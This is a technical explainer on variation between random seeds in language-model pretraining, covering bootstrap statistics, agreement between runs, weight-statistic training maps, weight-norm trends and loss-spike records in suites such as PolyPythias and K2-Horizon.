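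1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the experiment, at random and with replacement, so that some may come up twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the test items in the same way.
3. Score each drawn seed on the drawn items and average the results.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty.

In this invented example, 1 means a correct answer:

| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
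|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average accuracy is 7/12, or 0.58. One possible draw has seeds A, C and C and items 1, 2, 2 and 4. Seed A scores 0.75 on these items and seed C scores 0.25 both times, so the average is 0.42. The standard deviation of the averages over all possible draws is 0.22. Resampling only the seeds, or only the items, would give a standard deviation of 0.14 and make the result look more certain than it is.

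Sellam and colleagues used the method to test two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. One way, continuing to train the existing models on this text, lowered the average bias correlation from 0.423 to 0.261. Since each altered model came from one of the original runs, they could resample the two as a pair. The reduction disappeared in only 0.1% of the resamples (p = 0.001).

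They then compared these models with 25 new ones pretrained on the altered text from the start. The new models had a lower average correlation (0.192 versus 0.256), but the difference was not reliable (p = 0.132). Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005 and suggested a clear benefit.

The mathematical justification for the Multi-Bootstrap assumes many seeds and many items, so the method may be less accurate for the Stanford GPT-2 models, which have five seeds per size, or for PolyPythias, which has ten.

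### Equal accuracy, different answers

In PolyPythias, accuracy on multiple-choice tests varies little between seeds. Across four tests, Van der Wal and colleagues found only two of the 50 runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were seeds 3 and 4 at 410M parameters, and both became unstable during training.

But models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. Here are invented results for two models on 200 questions with four options each:

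| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 95 | 25 |
| Model A wrong | 25 | 55 |

Both models score 60%. If they choose the same wrong option on 30 of the 55 questions that both get wrong, they give the same answer to 125 questions and different answers to 75.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

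Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If each model chooses the four options equally often, chance agreement is 0.25, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Van der Wal and colleagues calculated kappa between each new run and the original Pythia run of the same size. Kappa rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. The finished models therefore disagreed about as often as the two in the example. Because every comparison was with the original run, these figures don't show how well the new runs agree with one another.

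Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the runs begin by choosing the same wrong answers, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. This fits the n-gram results, since models that rely mainly on word frequency should tend to favour the same options, correct or not. The peak's timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints in this analysis were at steps 512 and 3,000.

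### Gender measures in PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues also followed three gender benchmarks through training. The first tests grammatical agreement, such as matching "herself" to a female name, and the models began to learn it between steps 100 and 1,000. On the second, which uses simple sentence templates, they suddenly developed a strong preference for words such as "man" over "woman" during the same period. Bias also increased, but less sharply, on the third, CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions.

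The bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, with too few items or poorly written ones, rather than to real differences in bias. Their plots can't confirm this explanation because they show the spread over seeds but not the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Real differences between runs are possible, at least on another test. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on each of two BERT runs, the average bias correlations were 0.368 and 0.571, a reliable difference according to the Multi-Bootstrap (p = 0.009).

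*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) evaluates all ten 410M runs on several bias benchmarks, at 40 checkpoints per run. The ten include the two unstable runs, so the spread between its curves reflects both ordinary seed variation and instability.

### Four stages of convergence and divergence

Kappa registers only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions. For each context *c*, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of two runs, θ and θ′. They then averaged over pairs of runs and over contexts, and reversed the sign so that higher values mean greater similarity:

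$$\text{convergence}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The maximum is zero, when all runs make identical predictions.

They chose this measure over correlation because correlation can be low even when two models make nearly identical predictions. For example, two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, but their tiny deviations from an even spread are random, so the correlation between their predictions is close to zero.

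Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to 4,662 tokens of text held out from training, using five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They found four stages:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million | predictions stay close to an even spread and similarity hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 0.5 billion | the runs become more alike as they learn word frequencies |
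| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4.2 billion | the runs become less alike as they begin to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | 300 billion | the larger models gradually become more alike again |

The loss fell throughout, so the runs were getting better at predicting text even while they diverged. This can happen because models that rely only on word frequencies make similar but poor predictions. If each run then learns to use different contexts first, all of them can improve while becoming less alike.

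Reconvergence was faster in the larger models. In the smallest, similarity mostly levelled off after step 2,000 and ended close to its starting value, although training had changed the models' predictions. The untrained models were similar because they all gave every word roughly the same probability. After training, they made definite predictions that differed from run to run.

Reconvergence began at about the time the models became better at using earlier text, an improvement researchers associate with induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training. They did not remove or delay these heads, so the only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time.

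Trott found a similar pattern in a single grammatical choice, between sentences such as "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". The preferences of different Pythia seeds became strongly correlated after about 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, and earlier in larger models. The correlation then dipped and, in the larger models, recovered. These are not independent training runs, but the result shows that the dip doesn't depend on using KL divergence. Fehlauer and colleagues saw roughly the same stages on a broader grammar test.

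Kappa peaked around step 1,000, several hundred steps after the full distributions began moving apart, as measured by KL divergence. One possible reason is that two models can assign increasingly different probabilities to the same options and still rank the same one first.

### Common and rare words

Agreement on individual tokens varied widely around the average. During the third stage, predictions of common tokens stayed fairly similar across seeds, while predictions of rare tokens diverged sharply. By the end of training, the runs agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

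The runs also ended with more similar predictions for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Since function words are usually common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both frequency and part of speech. In that regression, more common tokens still showed greater agreement from about step 256 onwards.

The runs also agreed strongly on tokens that the finished models predicted very easily. Above a surprisal of about one bit (a probability of one half), agreement did not clearly fall further as tokens became harder to predict. Two runs may therefore complete "don" with "'t" equally confidently but make quite different predictions for a name.

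### Testing the four stages

Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the analysis on the MultiBERTs. They again saw divergence followed by slow reconvergence, but the first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 20,000, too late to show the first two stages. The Stanford GPT-2 runs have frequent early checkpoints and would allow a closer test. Chang and colleagues' five GPT-2 runs support part of the result, because the runs' predictions were most alike when they best matched word frequency.

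The boundaries in PolyPythias are also approximate. Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints whose step numbers roughly double each time, so the change to reconvergence could have happened anywhere between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Pythia has a checkpoint at step 3,000 that could narrow this range slightly.

The choice of seeds can also affect the average divergence between runs. The comparison used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At 410M parameters, seed 3 is one of the two unstable runs, and it appears in four of the ten pairs. If those four pairs had twice the divergence of the others, the average would be 40% higher than among the stable runs alone.

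The study gives neither a separate curve for each 410M seed nor an average without seed 3, so the effect of including seed 3 is unknown. An unstable run would probably make the 410M models look less alike, so removing it would strengthen the finding that larger models reconverge more. Seed 3 could also have changed the shape or timing of the curve. Anyone could check this by repeating the calculation with the eight stable seeds, whose checkpoints are public.

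Warm-up is harder to rule out as a cause. Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, through the first two stages and most of the third. At step 16 the rate is about 1% of its peak, which may explain why so little changes in the first stage. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the three smallest models have the same learning rates but differ in how much they converge, so the learning rate can't be the only cause. But this comparison doesn't show whether a longer warm-up would delay the stages.

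Belrose and colleagues retrained models with a longer warm-up and found no consistent effect on the n-gram curves. This makes it less likely that warm-up alone causes models' predictions to approach word frequencies early in training. But they did not measure agreement between seeds in the retrained models.

### Data order or initial weights

The ordinary PolyPythias seeds change both the initial weights and the data in each batch, although Trott describes them as sharing a data order. To separate the two effects, van der Wal and colleagues also released six other runs of the 160M model. Three were supposed to change only the data order, and three only the initial weights.

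Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used these runs in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* to study which kinds of text move a model's weights towards their final values. In most Pythia models, this effect was stronger for literature early in training and for scientific and technical text later. The pattern was nearly identical in the three runs with supposedly different initial weights, and varied somewhat more when the data order changed. They concluded that data order may matter slightly more than initialisation.

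*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later undermined that comparison. It found that the three "weight-seed" runs have new random weights at step 0, but by step 1 these match the original Pythia-160M weights exactly. The runs also use the original data order. At that point, only the Adam optimiser's record of past gradients distinguishes them, and it apparently still contains a gradient from the discarded weights.

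Tang and colleagues checked that training continued from the replaced weights by looking at rows of the input matrix that correspond to no real token. These rows get no updates from the training text, so they only shrink. In each run, their direction at the end of training was almost exactly the same as at step 1.

Nishida and colleagues therefore compared runs with the same initial weights, so the similarity of those runs is not evidence that initialisation has little effect. The same problem affects Dahiya and Blondin's test of the name task, because three of the nine runs in which they found the temporary error were closer to repeats of the original run than to runs with new initial weights.

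The three "data-seed" runs share the original run's initial weights but have different data orders, so they can be used to test the effect of data order. Those orders were meant to match the ones used by the ordinary seeds with the same numbers, but they don't, so comparing each data-seed run with its ordinary counterpart doesn't isolate the effect of initialisation.

Tang and colleagues retrained the 160M model with two new sets of initial weights and the original data order. They used all these models to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a teacher model to favour an animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a student model on them. They compared the student's preference for the animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the added preference.

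| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing data order. This is the best evidence here on the two factors, but it concerns one unusual form of similarity in one small model. It doesn't show which factor causes runs to give different answers or to diverge after step 256.

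Even runs with the same seed can develop differently. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original initial weights, data order and version of the training code, but on eight processors instead of 32. The preference passed between this copy and the original only about as well as between models with different data orders. Another copy used a newer version of the code, whose learning rate fell more slowly late in training, and it developed differently from both. Researchers measuring the effect of data order therefore need to compare it with the variation between repeats of the same run.

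They would also need to combine several sets of initial weights with several data orders. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned BERT with every combination of the two and found that initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in scores. But only the final classification layer started from random weights in that experiment, whereas every layer does in pretraining. PolyPythias doesn't include a comparable set of pretraining runs covering every combination.

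## Stages read from weight statistics, and two PolyPythias runs that went wrong

The two unstable PolyPythias runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M parameters, stand out from the other runs in simple statistics of their weights as well as in test accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues used these statistics to build training maps with five states. The maps clearly separate the two unstable runs from the others, but they are much weaker evidence that the other runs went through five distinct stages.

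### How to build a training map

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, introduced training maps as a way to compare many runs of the same model. There are four steps:

1. Compute the same statistics of the weights at every checkpoint.
2. Standardise each statistic to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that those with large values don't dominate.
3. Fit a hidden Markov model to the sequences of standardised statistics.
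4. Assign each checkpoint to one state, and draw an arrow between two states if at least one run moved from the first to the second.

Hu and colleagues used 14 statistics, including the L1 and L2 norms of the weights. The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2. A low ratio of L1 to L2 therefore means a few large weights dominate. Other statistics describe each weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions.

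A hidden Markov model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical statistics, and the next state depends only on the current one:

$$p(s_t=k\mid s_{t-1}=j)=A_{jk},\qquad z_t\mid s_t=k\;\sim\;\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here *s* is the state at checkpoint *t*, *z* is the list of standardised statistics, and *A*, *μ* and *Σ* are the values to fit. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a good fit on held-out runs and penalises extra parameters.

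A map is linear if all runs follow one path and forked if they take different paths. Hu and colleagues showed that changes to the training setup can create or remove forks. They trained 40 small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, and the map had several paths, some much slower than others. When they added layer normalisation and used smaller batches, the map became linear and the models learned about 30 times faster. Removing two stabilising features from an image classifier turned its linear map into a forked one.

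Runs can fork without a visible problem. In the five MultiBERTs runs with public checkpoints, the average weight first moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three. It ended at roughly the same value in all five, and their losses fell at about the same rate throughout.

### Forty-eight linear maps and two forks

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to all 50 runs. They used five states, numbered 0 to 4, at every model size. Forty-eight runs went through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M entered state 2 too early, skipped state 3, and later fell back to an earlier state. (Van der Wal and colleagues reserve the word "fork" for this kind of return.)

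The table shows the three most influential changes for some of the transitions, in standard deviations:

| Transition | Runs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | stable runs only | median bias −0.44, L2 norm −0.42, variance of weights −0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | seeds 3 and 4 only | largest singular value +1.41, variance of biases +1.79, variance of singular values +1.71 |
| 4 to 0 | seeds 3 and 4 only | ratio of L1 to L2 +2.76, variance of biases −2.43, variance of singular values −2.99 |

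In the bad runs, the matrices first came to stretch some directions much more than others, and this unevenness then collapsed. Accuracy fell sharply during the collapse. Both runs also had loss spikes, which van der Wal and colleagues saw in no other run.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, identified the same two runs from the models' outputs. They measured how much each checkpoint's predictions differed from those of the previous one, and excluded seeds 3 and 4 from their analysis because of the spikes. It is therefore well established that these runs were abnormal, but the cause has not been established. All ten 410M runs used the same settings, so the cause is probably the initial weights, the make-up of the batches or small hardware differences.

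### Distinct stages or slices of a steady drift

The steps at which the ordinary runs change state are less clear than the order. In one passage, van der Wal and colleagues place the first transition around step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around step 100,000. Their measured averages are mostly later:

| Model size | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
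| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

So the second and third transitions come between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as van der Wal and colleagues write later in the paper. The timing varies little between seeds in the four smaller model sizes, but at 410M the first transition varies by ±22,600 steps even without the two bad runs.

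These numbers could mean that the model that assigns checkpoints to states is dividing a steady drift into segments, though this is an inference that van der Wal and colleagues did not test. If a statistic rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, a five-state model must still assign each checkpoint to a state, and it fits best when it divides the run into five blocks of equal length. The 14M language model comes close to this pattern. After its first transition, the remaining four states last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. The division is less even at the other sizes, where the drift may change speed.

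Hu and colleagues' image classifiers show that smooth training can produce several states. Training was smooth in their 40 runs, and both norms rose at every transition, yet the best model of the runs had five states. With only the L2 norm as input, the best model had ten. The number of states therefore depends partly on which statistics the researcher includes.

Kishino and colleagues provide evidence that the weights of Pythia itself keep drifting. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the weights moved roughly like a random walk, so doubling the number of steps about doubled the squared distance from the starting point. The same doubling typically increased the equivalent measure for the models' predictions by only about 15%. A map based on weights can therefore keep changing state after the model's behaviour has largely settled.

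Some boundaries may still mark real changes. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* examined Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B parameters at intervals of 1,000 steps. Most norms changed smoothly, but the distribution of attention weights changed shape fairly suddenly around step 20,000, and the norms of the feed-forward weights peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000. Both changes came close to the second transition on the maps. Conjecture suggested the end of warm-up as a possible cause, but Pythia's warm-up ends long before then.

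Refitting the maps with four or six states could test the drift explanation. If the boundaries spread out again, they probably just divide the drift into slices. Any that stay in place are more likely to mark real transitions.

The standardisation also needs checking. Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardised each checkpoint's statistics across seeds, whereas Hu and colleagues standardised each run over time. Taken literally, the first method would remove any drift that all the runs share, and make it hard to explain why so many runs change state at nearly the same step.

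### What the maps predict

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether a map predicts a run's final accuracy. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts in a linear regression. For the 410M models, the regression explained 99% of the variance in accuracy.

This figure comes from only ten runs, and two of them are extreme. The regression scores seed 4 about 2.8 standard deviations below average, seed 3 about 0.6 below, and the other eight between 0.3 and 0.5 above. Giving each bad run its own score and all the stable runs the same one would reproduce over 99% of the variation in these scores. The regression therefore mainly separates out the two unusual runs, and is little guide to differences among normal ones.

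With only ten runs, a regression can appear to fit well even if its predictors are unrelated to the outcome. The five counts always add up to 154, the number of checkpoints, so four of them are free to vary. Four random predictors would give an average R² of 4/9, or 0.44. The R² values for the other sizes were 0.75 (14M), 0.64 (31M), 0.41 (70M) and 0.03 (160M), which show no consistent relationship.

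More usefully, maps fitted to smaller models can also be used to identify the bad runs. When Van der Wal and colleagues used the 31M, 70M and 160M models' maps to assign states to the 410M checkpoints, R² was still 0.96 or 0.97, but the 14M map gave only 0.18. The signs of instability therefore look similar across several sizes, although all these tests used the same ten 410M runs.

The maps do not provide an early warning. The prediction became reliable only when van der Wal and colleagues included at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training. On the finished maps, the bad runs depart from the normal path long before their scores fall. But that departure might not have been recognisable at the time if the standardisation uses values from the whole run, as in Hu and colleagues' method. Monitoring during training also has limits. In *K2-Horizon*, the gradient norm helped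 predict a loss spike only in the last ten steps before it.

### Why weight norms rise in some models and fall in others

The weight norm, one of the statistics underlying the states in a training map, behaves differently across suites, which is evidence against those states reflecting a general course of development. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured the norm at 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220M-parameter model from Google, and found that it grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) repeated the measurement on Ai2's OLMo 7B 0724 and found that the norm fell throughout pretraining.

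Merrill suggests that the difference could come from the strength of weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser or the size of the model. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step. A simplified equation shows how it interacts with the learning rate:

$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2\approx(1-2\eta\lambda)\,\|\theta_t\|^2+\eta^2c^2$$

Here *θ* is the weights, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the strength of weight decay. The equation assumes that the update, which has length *ηc*, is perpendicular to the weights, so the squared lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem.

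Without weight decay, updates of constant length that are perpendicular to the weights each add the same amount to the squared norm. The norm therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it did in T5. Merrill and colleagues found that T5's updates were nearly perpendicular to its weights for most of training.

With weight decay, growth and shrinkage balance when the norm reaches

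$$\|\theta\|=c\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

The norm moves towards this balance point whether it starts above or below it. The balance point falls with the learning rate, dropping to about a third of its value when the rate is cut to a tenth. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports a simulation of this effect, in which the norm stayed level at a constant learning rate but fell towards the end of a cosine decay.

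So the same mechanism can produce either trend, depending on the settings. In Merrill and colleagues' preliminary experiments on small models, the norm still grew with ordinary weight decay, but not with very strong decay. No comparable experiment isolates the cause in OLMo.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70B model whose norm peaked near step 200,000 of about 1.25 million and then gradually declined. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 1.6B model separately and found that they did not all change in the same way.

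| Model | Weights measured | Change in norm |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 220M | encoder, without embeddings | grows throughout |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | feed-forward blocks | rises, peaks at 42 to 84 billion tokens, then falls, less so in larger models |
| OLMo 7B 0724 | all except embeddings | falls throughout |
| K2-V2, 70B | whole model | rises, peaks at about 2 trillion tokens, then falls |
| OPEN-1B, 1.6B | query and key matrices | rises, stops growing at 120 to 180 billion tokens |
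| OPEN-1B, 1.6B | value matrices | grows throughout, at a slowing rate |

The disagreement could come partly from measuring different weights. A training map averages its norms over all the matrices, which can hide opposite trends within one model.

The normal move from state 2 to state 3 in the 410M runs includes a fall in the L2 norm, at around step 73,000. Conjecture attributes the falling norms in Pythia to weight decay. If that is right, this boundary could shift or disappear under a different weight decay setting, even if the model learned much the same things.

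### Outlier parameters and instability

A norm can fall even while a few weights grow. In OLMo 7B 0724, Merrill found that the gap between the largest weights and the median widened as training continued. A second measure divides the L2 norm by the L1 norm and multiplies the result by the square root of the number of weights. It equals 1 when all weights have the same size, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), and 2 for (2, 0, 0, 0). This measure fell at first but began to rise after step 40,000. Both results suggest outliers later in training.

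Merrill found a similar pattern in the activations, the values the network computes as it processes text. On 500 documents, their overall size shrank in every layer except the last, while a few individual activations became unusually large. The embedding layer had ten of these outliers, but layers past the twelfth had at most one each.

Both trends could make training less stable. When activations are small, layer normalisation can produce large gradients in the early layers. Very large values can cause rounding errors, especially when the hardware stores numbers with few bits. Merrill suggests these effects may explain the instability Ai2 encountered while training this model, but with only one run, there is no stable run to compare it with.

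With PolyPythias, researchers could apply Merrill's two measures to seeds 3 and 4 and to the eight stable 410M runs, and check whether outliers grew in the bad runs before the loss spiked. Such growth is plausible because the largest singular value rises on entering state 4, but a matrix can have a large singular value without any unusually large individual weights.

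## Loss spikes in public training records

The two PolyPythias runs with loss spikes are unusual because their developers kept the damaged models. When a serious spike occurs in a large run, engineers usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the steps after it. Training logs can therefore record much more instability than the released checkpoints show. Judging from the logs, many spikes seem to come from an interaction between the data and the model's current state, which makes them hard to prevent.

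### OPT, BLOOM and PaLM

The developers of three large early models publicly described their loss spikes, and each group tried a different remedy. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Meta's training logs for OPT record similar spikes, and the engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting. According to *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023), the BigScience project, which trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, reported that spikes stopped when it normalised the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

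These remedies point to different causes: particular batches, a learning rate that is too high, or a weakness in the network. To test whether the batches caused the spikes, Google's engineers trained on the same batches again from different checkpoints. The spikes did not recur, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. Whether a batch set off a spike therefore depended on the state of the model.

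### Benign and malignant spikes in K2-65B

Liu and colleagues saw many loss spikes while training K2-65B. They called spikes benign if they made no significant difference to the model and malignant if they were destructive.

They attribute the difference to gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1.0. A gradient of length 20 is cut to length 1, so one bad batch can't change the weights much. Most spikes came with large gradients, and clipping limited the damage. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps and included some small gradients, which clipping did not reduce.

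Liu and colleagues rolled the run back to avoid the malignant spikes. For each of the two major ones, they first let training continue for a few steps and released the resulting checkpoints separately. The ordinary checkpoints would not have captured either spike. The 120 public ones from the main part of training are about 2,800 steps apart, so a 100-step spike can easily fall between them.

Later projects also judge a spike mainly by how long it lasts. *K2-V2*'s training rolled back automatically only for wide spikes, because these had sometimes lowered scores on other tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, reports that wide spikes can push benchmark results close to random guessing. When Ling's training program detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the same data into a later batch, which makes sense only if the data is not harmful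 in itself. If the spike continues, the program lowers the learning rate.

### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* has the most detailed public record, covering every pretraining run of six models. To count spikes on a common scale, its developers used a score from *K2-V2* that measures how far the loss *y* lies above its recent level:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_t=\operatorname*{median}_{s\in W(t)}|y_s-m_s|$$

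Here *m* is the median loss over a trailing window *W* that covers 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance between the loss and *m* in that window. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. The formula uses medians because a few extreme values hardly change them.

An episode starts when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. One brief spike in the 375B model reached a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89. If the MAD was 0.008, then z = 0.18 / (1.4826 × 0.008) = 15.2, close to the value of about 15 that the developers report. With the same baseline and MAD, these invented losses form a single episode:

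| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| z | 5.9 | 15.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The dip below 2 at step 4 does not end the episode, because z is above 2 again at step 5.

The program that monitored the 375B run during training used a cruder rule. It intervened if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and rose above 1.2 at least once. Fixed limits like these have to match the run's normal loss. The 375B model trained in two parts on different data, and its average loss in the second part was around 1.0, so the first condition would have held most of the time even without a spike.

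After a spike, the run resumed from a saved checkpoint. The developers call this a restart if it went back to the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps earlier, and a rollback if it went back further. The accepted path is the chain of segments that led to the final model, and everything else is a discarded branch.

| Run | Steps | Episodes, accepted path | Episodes, discarded branches | Share discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
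|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, part 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, part 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

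Half of the spike episodes on the accepted path of the 375B model's first part lasted four steps or fewer. Their size varied greatly, with a median peak of about z = 17 and a maximum of about z = 950.

In these records, the 7B model had four times as many spike episodes on its accepted path as the 32B. By contrast, Walsh and colleagues found in experiments for OLMo 2 that spikes became more common as models grew.

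### Instability on discarded branches

In the 375B model's pretraining, 69% of the episodes in the first part and 35% in the second are on discarded branches. Anyone who studies only the checkpoints that led to the final model will therefore underestimate how unstable its training was. On the accepted path, the first part had about 40 episodes per 100,000 steps, hardly more than the 7B model's 37. The two runs differ much more in their rollback rates, with 13.8 per 100,000 steps for the 375B model and 3.9 for the 7B model.

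The worst spikes are also more likely to be missing from the accepted path, because they prompt engineers to restart from an earlier step. In one, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers resumed from about 2,100 steps before the spike began, and the accepted path has no spike over the same steps.

The largest rollback discarded about 141 billion tokens of training in the 375B model and about 441 billion in the 7B model. Not every rollback was a response to a loss spike, but 35 of the 40 in the 375B model followed one.

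### Repeated spikes near step 199,538

One series of failures in the 375B model helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model's state. Near step 199,555 of the first part, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between there and step 199,542.

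Engineers then went back to step 196,000. This time the run passed the same point without a spike, as did four later resumes at step 199,500. But new spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. (The developers deliberately left the program free to retry without limit, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could decide how far to go back.)

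Five attempts failed within five steps of each other, but this is weak evidence of a bad batch. They all began from the same weights and optimiser state, so they would have followed nearly the same path to failure even without one. The rollback to step 196,000 is more informative. Large training jobs are not perfectly deterministic, so after 3,500 steps of retraining the model would have reached step 199,538 in a slightly different state. If it then saw the same batches, as resumed runs normally do, those batches can't have been enough on their own to cause the spike. They may still have triggered it in a model that was already vulnerable. The later spikes suggest that the model remained vulnerable after passing the original batches.

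This fits what happened with PaLM, and comparisons across the K2-Horizon models support it too. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on identical batches with the same learning rate and weight decay, but the 3.7B had 225 episodes on its accepted path and the 36B had 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and the 7B had 403 episodes to the 32B's 100. The batches alone therefore can't explain the differences. The models in each pair also differ in size and architecture, and the 36B uses only about 4.7 billion of its parameters for each token, so these comparisons can't show which property is responsible.

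### When spikes occur

In K2-V2, a 70B model, the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training, as did 91% of those in the K2-Horizon 0.9B. Both models used a cosine learning-rate schedule. The other K2-Horizon models held the learning rate at its peak after warm-up, and only 43% to 67% of their spike episodes came in the first 40% of training. The developers suggest that the high learning rate let spikes continue until late in training.

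Walsh and colleagues' tests of several peak learning rates for OLMo 2 7B provide direct evidence that a very high rate can cause spikes. At ten times the original rate, the model had several spikes during warm-up and did not fully recover. At two, three and four times the original rate, it trained normally.

The evidence on timing is weaker because no two of the K2 runs differ only in their schedule. Compared with the 3.7B to 36B models, the 0.9B model also had a smaller vocabulary, smaller batches, a higher peak learning rate and less than a quarter of the training tokens. K2-V2 and the 32B model, which the developers consider its closest counterpart, differ in size, data and batch size. Each combination of schedule and model size also has only one run.

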